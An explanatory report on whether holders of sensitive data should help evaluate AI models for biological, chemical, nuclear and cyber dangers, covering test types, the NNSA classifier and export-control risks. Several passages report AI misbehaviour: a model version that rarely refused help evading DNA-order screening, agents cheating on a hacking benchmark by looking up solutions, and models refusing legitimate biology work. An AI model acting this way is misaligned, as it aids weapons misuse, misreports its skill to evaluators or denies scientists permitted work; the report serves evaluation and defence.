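# Getting holders of sensitive data to contribute to dangerous capability evaluations of AI

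## What are dangerous capability evaluations, and what would outside data add to them?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform, or help a person perform, tasks that could cause severe harm. Most published evaluations concern biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The evaluator, meaning whoever builds or runs the test, may be an AI company checking its own model before release, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), or an independent group such as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose tests several AI companies use.

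Evaluators lack some of the knowledge that would make these tests realistic. Drug companies have unpublished toxicity results, security vendors have records of real break-ins, and government laboratories do work that is secret by law. Each of these is a data holder, meaning an organisation that owns or controls non-public data or know-how in a hazardous field. The kind of test determines whether evaluators need a data holder's help, and for what.

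### The main kinds of test

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, so a computer can usually do the marking. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, often with images, and its writers looked for problems whose answers nobody could find online. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the published safety reports of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are the easiest kind of test to compare between models and over time.

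In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely and try to get dangerous help from it. OpenAI tried a new form of this on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the system card (the safety report a company publishes with a model) quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Two leading experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to seek ideas about new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They worked in a secure environment and shared the details with nobody outside the group. They judged the model weak at producing such ideas.

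In an agent task, the evaluator gives the model a goal and tools, and the model has to work out the steps. Tests of hacking ability often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. Biology tasks mostly use software tools. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces a set of tasks called ABC-Bench. In one of them, the model writes the code for a laboratory robot.

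An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. The research group Active Site ran one in 2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe and reanalyse it in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted hands-on tasks modelled on work with viruses. Some had language models to help them, and the others had only the internet. Uplift studies come closest of any test to showing whether AI would help someone cause harm, but they are slow and expensive, so companies cannot easily repeat them for every model.

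Companies base their safeguards on the results. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because, after testing, it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI rates its models against thresholds called "High" and "Critical", and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biological tests for each. OpenAI treated the earlier GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. It showed the US government their capabilities in advance and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners.

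Evaluations also inform narrower decisions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that one version of the model, with its outer filters off, refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models in the same condition had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. SecureBio produced its preliminary findings four days after it first got access, and the public release followed about two and a half weeks later. A data holder who wants to contribute to a test on that timetable has to do so before the model exists.

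### Where a data holder could help

Suppose an evaluator wanted to know how well a model could help a beginner run a brewery, and a brewing company agreed to help. The company could contribute at several points, listed in the table from least to most sensitive.

| Contribution | What the brewing company would do | What leaves the company |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a human baseline | Ten brewers sit the same test as the model | Staff time and ten scores |
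| Grading | A head brewer marks the model's plans for a new beer | Marks, with brief reasons |
| Writing questions | A brewer describes a batch that stopped fermenting and asks why | Know-how, in small pieces |
| Choosing realistic threats | Managers explain that dirty hoses ruin more batches than bad recipes do, so the test should cover cleaning | A view of what goes wrong, perhaps with cases |
| Building a test environment | Engineers help to simulate the brewery's control room, faults included | The design of working systems |
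| Supplying unpublished answers | The company releases the outcomes of forty trial batches, which the model has to predict | Selected results |
| Handing over raw data | The company copies ten years of batch records | Everything in the records |

The order is approximate. Advice on threats, for example, could be a general remark that intruders prefer stolen passwords to rare software flaws, or it could be a sensitive list of customers who suffered break-ins. Grading reveals little of what the company knows, although the graders may have to read dangerous material that the model has written. An answer is usually more sensitive than its question, because the question reveals what the company finds difficult, while the answer is a fact the company paid to learn.

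Contributions near the top of the table can matter a good deal. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see only that the new model was somewhat better. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, which is much more worrying. Good baselines are hard to get, however. The scores of the biologists who attempted ABC-Bench varied widely, which SecureBio attributes partly to motivation and coding ability. Practising specialists from a company that does such work every day might give a steadier comparison.

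OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which Turner also describes, is a test built on unpublished answers. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made public. For each one, the model reads about the experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Since the results were not public, the model should not have been able to recall them from its training data.

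### Why evaluators want new material

Tests become less useful over time for two reasons. One is saturation, which happens when models score so high on a test that their scores no longer distinguish them. This can happen well below 100%. OpenAI used an easier, single-answer form of the Virology Capabilities Test and reported the same score, 59%, for its models o1 and o3. On the harder form that SecureBio recommends, in which the model has to select every correct choice, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may have been saturated, which would have hidden a real improvement.

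The other problem is contamination, in which test questions or answers leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Evaluators guard against it by keeping questions private or replacing them. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, and 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, but either way the old test was no longer informative.

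The clearest record of the trend in biology is a public dashboard where SecureBio posts all its scores. It covers more than three years, nine AI companies and over a dozen measures, and shows frontier models scoring above the human-expert baselines. SecureBio also uses it to detect saturation. In SecureBio's pre-release assessment, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. Better models could still score higher, but evaluators can no longer use the test in the simplest way, which was to treat a score below the experts' as a reason to think a model safe.

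Ho and Berg had found much the same in June 2025. Of the three public benchmarks that AI companies used most, all but the Virology Capabilities Test were largely saturated. They could say little about most other tests because the companies published so little. Anthropic, for example, set a threshold of five times the performance of people who had only the internet, and put that performance at 25%. That makes the threshold 125%, and Anthropic had not explained whether scores could exceed 100%. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had, as far as Ho and Berg could tell, published nothing about biological testing. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but made the risk plausible enough to justify Anthropic's precautions. Reducing the uncertainty would probably take harder tests.

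Harder tests may soon be solved too. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that simulated a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built tougher ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. On December 1, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) announced that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

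The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the simulation still differed from a real company. Nobody defended the network during the attacks, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and entirely on the fictional company's premises, with no real users and none of the old systems that accumulate in real firms. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. A company that runs or defends large networks could help fill several of these gaps. That would make the test more realistic but not necessarily harder, since neglected old systems often help intruders.

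Some cyber tests are still hard enough to measure further improvement in models. Irregular, a private evaluator, tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of Irregular's easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of its hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level.

### Why a drug company's safety data can be hazardous

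Drug developers measure how poisonous their candidate molecules are so they can drop those that are too toxic. With enough measurements, they can train a model to predict the toxicity of molecules that nobody has made yet. They can then connect that model to a generative model, a program that proposes new molecules. The program searches for molecules with higher scores, and predicted toxicity lowers a molecule's score.

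In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published an experiment in which they reversed this scoring, so that predicted toxicity counted in a molecule's favour. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the system generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that it predicted to be more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them, so the toxicity of the new structures remains a prediction. The researchers withheld the operational detail. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from King's College London, the university of one of the researchers, calls the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs.

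In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough such agents. That is a reasonable point about how much an attacker would gain from a new molecule, which they would still have to make. It is less relevant to a drug company deciding whether to share its records, because measurements collected to keep patients safe can also guide a search for poisons.

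To find out whether a model can predict toxicity, an evaluator needs measurements that the model has never seen, and those measurements are themselves hazardous. They would remain so even if a company removed project names and everything of commercial value. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information, and it needs different precautions from those that protect a trade secret.

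### The case that private data is not needed

Even so, evaluators may not need data holders. Much of the know-how behind a good question comes from people they can hire. Public material can be fresh enough, as OpenAI showed when it rebuilt ExploitBench from recent flaws. Other tasks need no secret answer because evaluators can check the result. SecureBio, for example, tested a model's code for a laboratory robot by running it on a real robot three times, and DNA sequencing confirmed success each time.

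Evaluators can also commission new experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that benchmarks built on images and charts from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, with its failed experiments and conflicting observations. Company archives are full of records of such work, but any competent laboratory could produce more on request if the biology is harmless and routine.

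Confidential material also makes a test harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private benchmark of 33 questions on biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues could not tell from the description whether it required reasoning or only recalling facts. None of the three company reports they studied included a sample question. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example, with parts removed if necessary, would preserve most of the benefit of secrecy, but a data holder might refuse to allow even that.

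There is also a gap between any benchmark and real-world risk. Turner (2026) announced a long review of this gap in September, in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. People who doubt that language models add much to the biological threat argue that an attacker would also need hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is difficult to get. Ho and Berg think the point about hands-on skill is somewhat overstated, but agree that existing tests did not fully address either point. More elaborate tests can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI had an outside firm measure how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, but said it did not yet have a threshold for a worrying result.

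By mid-2025 models were already beating expert virologists on SecureBio's questions, yet in Active Site's uplift study, novices with access to such models did not succeed significantly more often overall than novices with only the internet. A reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, suggests that bad advice from the models explains part of this result, which some readers had taken as proof that hands-on skill was the real barrier. In one task, the original study counted 56 participants in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them, about 21%, went on to succeed. From the participants' notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues worked out that just 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method, which would put the success rate at the hands-on step as high as 41%. That is an upper estimate, because many of the others might have failed anyway.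 The researchers also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They learned this from the trial's own records and could not have learned it from a drug company's archive.

### Where private data is hard to replace

These objections are strongest for general question benchmarks and for red-teaming, where the evaluator mainly needs skilled people. They also hold for uplift studies, which need volunteers, laboratory space and money far more than secret data. Data holders could still lend staff to any of these evaluations at little risk to themselves.

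The objections are weaker for tests of cyberattacks. Security vendors watch real intrusions as they happen, and a former employee's knowledge of how attackers behave soon goes out of date. An evaluator can build a network from public guidance, as AISI largely did for Zero Energy, but only the people who run real networks know which odd combinations of old and new systems they contain. Vendors would have to keep contributing, however, because a description of last year's attacks becomes less useful each month, and the models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them on it.

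Private data is hardest to replace when the correct answer exists only in somebody's files and nobody can safely or lawfully produce it again. This is true of measurements of very toxic substances and of much knowledge about nuclear weapons, which governments keep classified. Public literature is a poor substitute because a test drawn from it mostly measures how well a model has absorbed published material. On ABC-Bench, models did best where good published instructions existed and worse on the one task that had none. SecureBio could build that task without private data because a computer can check the answer, but there is no such check for a compound's effect on a living animal.

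Even then, an evaluator may need far less than the whole archive. Suppose each private result gives one right-or-wrong question, and a model's true accuracy is 70%. With 21 results, the number OpenAI collected for Bio-Probe, the margin of error is about plus or minus 20 percentage points, which is too wide to separate most models. Narrowing it to five points would take roughly 320 results. That is a small fraction of a large drug company's records, and the company could choose which results to release.

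## What have data holders contributed so far?

Only a handful of data holders have publicly helped test AI for dangerous capabilities. Most lent experts or created new material without sharing their own files. The most sensitive contribution on record came from a US nuclear agency.

### Nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the US nuclear stockpile. Its staff can recognise which details would actually help someone build a weapon. An AI company without such experts may be unable to tell whether its model has given a dangerous answer or a confidently wrong one, and secrecy law prevents the agency from simply explaining the difference.

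The NNSA and Anthropic started with capability testing. From April 2024, NNSA specialists red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find ways people could use the models to develop weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* describes this pilot, which was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use, and the testing took place in a top-secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment. Testing the model there let the specialists draw on classified knowledge without giving it to the company.

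Anthropic did not disclose what the specialists found, so the public does not know how well the models did. It said it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations that could run their own tests.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of what it calls nuclear risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic then used the list to build a safeguard, a classifier that sorts text into categories much as a spam filter sorts email.

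Neither side could share its best evidence for checking the classifier, because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They used synthetic prompts instead. Anthropic generated a set of harmful and innocent prompts from a smaller set of examples that the NNSA supplied, then ran the classifier on them. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 synthetic prompts.

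In these preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves roughly 80 innocent ones. Even with no false alarms on 80 prompts, the true rate could be almost 4%. That could mean many false alarms in practice, since most people who ask a chatbot about nuclear matters have innocent reasons.

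The classifier did raise some false alarms once Anthropic applied it to a share of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

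Neither side has mentioned any payment. Anthropic gained expertise it could not have hired. The NNSA gained an early look at frontier models and a working defence against the kind of misuse it exists to prevent. Its work also fit White House policy, since a presidential memorandum of October 2024 called on the Energy Department to test AI in classified settings.

Anthropic also said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. Sharing would be much harder if the NNSA had classified its list, because each new company would need staff with security clearances.

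The 96% figure often cited as the partnership's result measures only how well a filter recognises certain conversations, not what Claude could teach a weapon-builder if the filter failed. The red-teaming addressed that question, but its results are still secret.

### A public test of cyber defence

In September 2025 Meta and the security company CrowdStrike released CyberSOCEval, a free benchmark named after the security operations centre (SOC), the team in a large organisation that watches for attacks. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's two tests.

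CrowdStrike contributed data to an evaluation that covers malware, or malicious software. It ran samples in its Falcon Sandbox, an isolated environment, and recorded what each one did. The model being tested reads these records and answers 609 multiple-choice questions. The samples were all already public and included ransomware, password stealers and tools that disable security software.

The other test has 588 questions about 45 threat intelligence reports, which describe attackers, their tools and their methods. The reports came from CrowdStrike and US government bodies such as the National Security Agency. In both tests, Meta's Llama models drafted most of the questions, and human experts checked the drafts and edited them where necessary. A model scores a point only if it selects every correct option and no wrong one, so random guessing would earn less than 2%.

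CrowdStrike contributed the sandbox records, some of its own reports and much of the labour, with 13 of the 23 authors working there. Anyone could have obtained the same malware, so the company contributed more analysis and judgement than secrets. CrowdStrike (2025) announced the benchmark at its own conference, Fal.Con, and said the benchmark would help customers adopt AI systems with confidence. It also listed incident response among the skills tested, although Deason and colleagues had left that for future work. Meta said it hoped the security community would improve the benchmark.

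A Microsoft team soon found a bug in the code for the malware test, and Deason and colleagues corrected the scores in October 2025. If the test had been private, outsiders would have had little chance of finding the mistake.

Two later sets of scores come from companies testing their own models. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) gives results for a small model specialised in security. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports scores on 478 of the malware questions for several models from the security firm Alias Robotics and for the small open model underlying one of them.

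| Source | Models tested | Malware analysis | Threat intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deason and colleagues, corrected 2025 scores | Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek | 23–34% | 43–53% |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | One small security model | 33% | 55% |
| Mayoral-Vilches, October 2026 | Four models, from very small to large | 20–30% | Not tested |

These numbers do not show that progress has stopped, because Microsoft's model is small and Mayoral-Vilches switched off or limited his models' reasoning in the runs shown here. The strongest models of late 2026 may do far better. The threat-intelligence scores are also hard to compare, because in 2025 the models received the reports as images and scored five to ten points higher when they received the text instead. Microsoft's model accepts only text, so its apparent lead over the 2025 models may be due to the format.

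CyberSOCEval was designed to measure skill at defence and gives only indirect evidence about how dangerous a model is. A model that can explain how malware switches off an antivirus program could give an attacker useful information, but no question requires the model to write malware or break into anything. AISI's cyber ranges, by contrast, require a model to carry out an attack from start to finish on its own.

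An evaluator can't assume that the best defender is also the best attacker. *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, December 2026) reports a comparison by the technology company Cisco in which one model was better at breaking in, while others were better at investigating and repairing the damage. A low score on CyberSOCEval, which tests defensive skills, would therefore be a poor reason to call a model safe.

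### What security companies keep back

CrowdStrike's most valuable material is telemetry, the records its software collects from customers' machines. In *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), CrowdStrike points out that AI developers lack comparable access to intelligence from thousands of customer environments. It presents this access as the difference between a model that does well on a public benchmark and one that is useful in a particular network, and as a reason CrowdStrike is well placed to define how the industry measures AI. A company that sees its data this way has little reason to give it to an evaluator.

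CrowdStrike's *Benchmaxxing* (2026) describes the company's private tests, which run on detailed replicas of customers' networks and imitate the methods of real attackers. CrowdStrike adds new material, rotates the sets it uses for checking, and separates the people who write the tests from those who build the systems under test. It measures cost, speed and stealth as well as success. The company gave no scores and did not say whether outside evaluators may use the tests.

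CrowdStrike has some good reasons for secrecy. Besides contamination, developers who repeatedly check their systems against the same public questions end up fitting the systems to those questions. AI agents also cheat. CrowdStrike cites the security firm Dreadnode, which found cheating in more than a third of the successful attempts at individual tasks on Cybench, a public hacking benchmark. Some agents had looked up write-ups of the attacks they were supposed to work out.

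The company also argues that a public test can help attackers directly by revealing which weaknesses defenders consider important. Attackers may then look for weaknesses that nobody measures. This is an argument against publishing a test, not against contributing to a government institute that would keep it secret. CrowdStrike's commercial interest applies in both cases.

CrowdStrike's private work may also be more relevant to dangerous capability than CyberSOCEval is. The company wants to know whether AI can reproduce an attacker's behaviour closely enough to test a customer's defences. A model that can do that in an exercise may be able to do it in a real attack.

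Other companies have published tests without releasing records of their customers' break-ins, in some cases by inventing the material. AWS and Microsoft both run enormous cloud services and must see plenty of real attacks, but each has built a benchmark from invented material. AWS wrote every code sample for one of its security benchmarks from scratch, based on real patterns, and said this avoided intellectual-property concerns and contamination. In 2,707 of the samples, the model has to work out whether a flaw in the code is exploitable, given how the surrounding system is set up. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* asks AI agents to read threat-intelligence reports and write rules for detecting attacks. The attacks are staged, so the correct answers are known and no real victim is involved.

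GreyNoise, a threat-intelligence company, uses real data and runs the test itself. It has spent eight years recording how attackers probe and break into systems connected to the internet. In November 2026 it launched an index that tests 46 models on 145 problems, which involve writing detection rules and reconstructing attacks. GreyNoise checks the answers against its own recordings and labels, and also reports each model's refusal rate, speed and cost. GreyNoise gets publicity for the data it sells, and outsiders get scores without GreyNoise handing its archive to another evaluator. However, outsiders have to trust GreyNoise's labels, and the tasks are again defensive.

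Private companies sometimes contribute to tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. SpecterOps contributed its staff's skill to help AISI build its Zero Energy range. Booz Allen, a US government contractor, publishes its own index. Its *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model carried out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. As a contractor that urges the United States to invest in both AI attack and AI defence, Booz Allen has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Other evaluators therefore have reason to repeat the test, though this commercial interest does not make the result wrong.

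### Biology

In biology, mostly individual experts have contributed to public tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test drew on specialists' know-how, some of which must have come from years of work in their employers' laboratories, but it did not require them to hand over any organisation's records. A virologist who knows why a procedure tends to fail may have learned it from failures that the laboratory never published. Experts who write test questions therefore already contribute some private knowledge, usually without any decision by the institution where they learned it.

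Gary Ackerman and colleagues described the Biothreat Benchmark Generation project in three papers in late 2025. The researchers started by dividing an attack with bacteria into categories and then into tasks, including practical matters that a purely scientific test would miss. They also considered attackers with different levels of skill. They collected more than 7,000 candidate questions from invited contributors, red-teaming and existing benchmarks, and kept 1,010 after removing duplicates and questions that would reveal little about whether a model helps an attacker. The main contribution was expert judgement about which steps matter, and the method did not depend on a company's private results.

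LatchBio, which makes software for analysing biological data, has contributed a benchmark with a different aim: it measures how often models refuse requests. The company complains that models refuse legitimate work, which makes them less useful to scientists who might develop treatments and vaccines. But a test of refusals cannot show whether a model is capable of causing harm. A model might refuse an innocent question about a virus because it has dangerous capabilities and a cautious developer, or because it has learned to avoid certain words.

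LatchBio's benchmark, which measures whether models refuse too much, is still useful to evaluators alongside tests of whether they refuse too little. SecureBio, for example, found in its pre-release work on GPT-6.2 Astra that one version refused too little. A developer could fix that by making the model refuse almost everything, and a test like LatchBio's would show that it was refusing legitimate requests too.

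No pharmaceutical company is publicly known to have given proprietary data to a dangerous capability evaluation, so other companies' lawyers have no public example to study or copy. One may have done so in confidence, since AI companies often describe their private tests in a few lines and a drug company might not want its name attached to a test about weapons.

The closest example of data holders contributing sensitive data is Bio-Probe, OpenAI's test built on academics' unpublished results. Academics usually intend to publish such results, so they lose little by sharing them early with an evaluator, as long as nobody else publishes first. A drug company, however, may never intend to publish its toxicity records, and publishing some of them would be hazardous.

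### Two forums that leave the data outside

Evaluators also share information with each other. In 2026 NTI, a US non-profit formerly known as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, set up a group for people who test AI models' biological capabilities. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* sets out the group's aims and rules. Participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. They attend by invitation, NTI does not publish their names, and nobody may reveal who said what. SecureBio gives the group technical advice.

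The group wants to make evaluation results comparable. Two evaluators can report different scores for the same model because one set the model's reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max", and published reports do not always give the setting. Members are to agree on a template for reporting such details. They will also study how benchmark scores relate to uplift study results, and which capabilities current tests miss.

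The rules exclude nearly everything that only a data holder could offer. Members may discuss only lawfully public information, and only in general terms. NTI will not request or distribute proprietary or confidential information, and members must not disclose it. The rules also bar exact prompts, laboratory troubleshooting advice and the non-public content of benchmarks. Anonymising data does not exempt it from the ban. NTI also promises not to ask for proprietary information when it interviews prospective members.

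These rules make sense for a group that includes both Chinese and American organisations, because members would probably have found it much harder to get permission to attend if they had been expected to share secrets. The group may also outline general study designs that each organisation then carries out alone. A data holder could apply one of these designs to its own material, but the group could not receive any results that the data holder kept confidential.

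In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to confidentially share information about weaknesses in AI systems, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The agreement is between AI companies, so drug companies, independent security vendors and government laboratories are not parties to it, though members Amazon, Google and Microsoft also know a great deal about cyberattacks from their other businesses. An AI company that received a data holder's material would still need the data holder's permission to pass it on. The NNSA's nuclear work is an example of how to arrange this, because the agency prepared a version of its knowledge that could be shared outside the agency.

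### Who contributes, and in what form

The public record is small and favours contributors who wanted publicity. In it, companies that give their own material usually give it to tests of whether AI is useful in their line of work. CrowdStrike, GreyNoise and AWS want AI that can defend networks, and LatchBio wants models that answer biologists' questions. These companies have customers who care about the results.

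Tests for dangerous AI capabilities have depended more on governments, non-profit groups and hired specialists. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had a public duty to prevent the misuse it was testing for. A drug company would have no such duty, and helping to test a chatbot would be unlikely to win it customers.

No data holder in these cases is known to have given an evaluator its complete private archive. Contributors instead offered their specialists or made substitutes for the real data, such as invented prompts, staged attacks or a short list of warning signs. A few released selected results. GreyNoise used its real recordings but did the testing itself.

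Substitutes for sensitive data lose some realism. Anthropic found that real conversations about nuclear weapons were more complex and surprising than invented ones, and a recording of public malware on a single machine is much simpler than an intrusion into a company's network. That loss is acceptable for many tests, but an invented toxicity measurement would be useless for checking whether a model's answer is correct.

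## What legal risks does a contributor take on?

Some of the legal risks of helping with an evaluation come from statutes and regulations that carry penalties, while others rest on lawyers' arguments by analogy that no court has yet ruled on. US law matters most here because most leading AI companies and many possible contributors are American.

### Export controls

The United States restricts exports of information as well as goods. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains how tests of AI models' biological capabilities could break two sets of rules, even if everyone involved works in the country.

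The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The EAR control "technology", meaning the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Dangerous pathogens and toxins are controlled items, so the rules can apply to a company's private notes on how to produce one.

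The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), administered by the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), are stricter. They cover military items, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. Even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model could help someone weaponise a pathogen might need government permission.

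Both sets of rules exempt information that is generally available to the public. The exemption usually doesn't cover a company's proprietary data or confidential test results, which evaluators want because models can't have seen them. The rules can also apply to a model's answers, even if the model was trained only on public sources, because it may combine those sources into something new.

A contributor can make an export without sending anything abroad. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States, for example by showing them a file, counts as an export to that person's country. The rule matters a good deal to evaluation teams because they often include foreign specialists.

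Suppose a US biotechnology company writes a test question based on its confidential work with a controlled pathogen. The answer explains how the company solved a production problem. The company emails the question and answer to an evaluation team in San Francisco that includes a Canadian citizen who is not a US permanent resident.

The company's lawyers would check whether the email contains the kind of information the rules control and whether that information is public. A production method is probably controlled, but a question about spotting a mislabelled graph probably isn't. The information in the email isn't public, so the company exports it to Canada when the Canadian opens the email.

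Whether the email is legal depends on which rules apply. Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The EAR let companies share certain biological technology with nationals of member countries without a licence, so the email would often be legal. Under the ITAR, the company would need permission first. The ITAR have some exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but these don't cover controlled information about biological agents.

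| Who opens the email | If the EAR apply | If the ITAR apply |
|---|---|---|
| A US citizen | No licence needed | No permission needed |
| The Canadian | Often no licence needed | Permission needed |
| A citizen of a country outside the Australia Group | Licence usually needed | Permission needed |

A first licence from either agency can take a month or more, while AI companies try to finish their evaluations within weeks. A data holder that plans ahead can avoid some of the delay, because both agencies can approve repeated transfers to named recipients for several years. Adding a foreign team member may still require a new application. The original email may also be the first of several exports, since the team will exchange prompts, model answers and graders' notes. The company could insist on a team of US citizens, but the test would lose some of the best specialists.

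Lending staff instead of data still carries legal risk. The EAR also forbid Americans anywhere in the world to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. A company scientist who gets a model to describe how to develop such weapons might worry about breaking this rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think that good-faith testing should not count as a violation, but BIS had not explicitly confirmed this when they wrote.

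OpenAI has complained about the same rules. In October 2025, its chief global affairs officer wrote to the White House science office, asking for BIS and DDTC to give general permission for AI safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or to confirm that companies don't need it (Lehane, 2025). Vetted staff could then work without "a lengthy license approval process". The letter is evidence that the rules hinder testing in practice, although Lehane gives no example of a test that OpenAI delayed or dropped. He also asks for relief from many other regulations, including state laws on AI.

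In December 2025, five weeks after the letter, Bloomfield and colleagues were still urging both agencies to issue guidance on AI biosecurity tests and to create narrow exemptions. Later guidance could change the answers in the table, so a contributor should check with both agencies before sending anything.

The export rules and their civil and criminal penalties are written law, but how they apply to AI tests is mostly lawyers' interpretation. Bloomfield and colleagues cite no case of the government punishing an evaluator. The chance of prosecution may be small, but a company that relies on export licences for its ordinary business would have a lot to lose by annoying the agencies that grant them.

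Export law also gives AI companies, but not data holders, a reason to take part in testing. If a public model gave controlled information to a foreign user, the developer might be responsible for an illegal export.

### Promises to patients, customers and partners

Privacy statutes and contracts often bar companies from sharing data they hold, and courts routinely enforce these restrictions. Contributing such data to an AI evaluation, like any other disclosure, might breach them.

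US health privacy law restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors can do with identifiable patient records. It doesn't directly cover most drug companies, but it covers many of the hospitals that run their trials. Patients' consent forms may also limit later uses of the data. European privacy law applies to drug companies directly and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover. It still covers data in which codes replace patients' names, as long as the company keeps the key.

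Much of the material that evaluators want doesn't involve patients. Toxicity results often come from cells or animals, and a question about a failed laboratory procedure can be written without medical records. Patient privacy should therefore be a smaller obstacle than it is in most medical data sharing.

Security vendors have a harder problem, because a customer's contract might let them use records of a break-in to improve their own products but not address testing another company's AI. Removing the customer's name may not make the records anonymous, since an unusual network can identify its owner. If a test exposed a break-in that the customer had never announced, the customer could sue the vendor for breach of contract.

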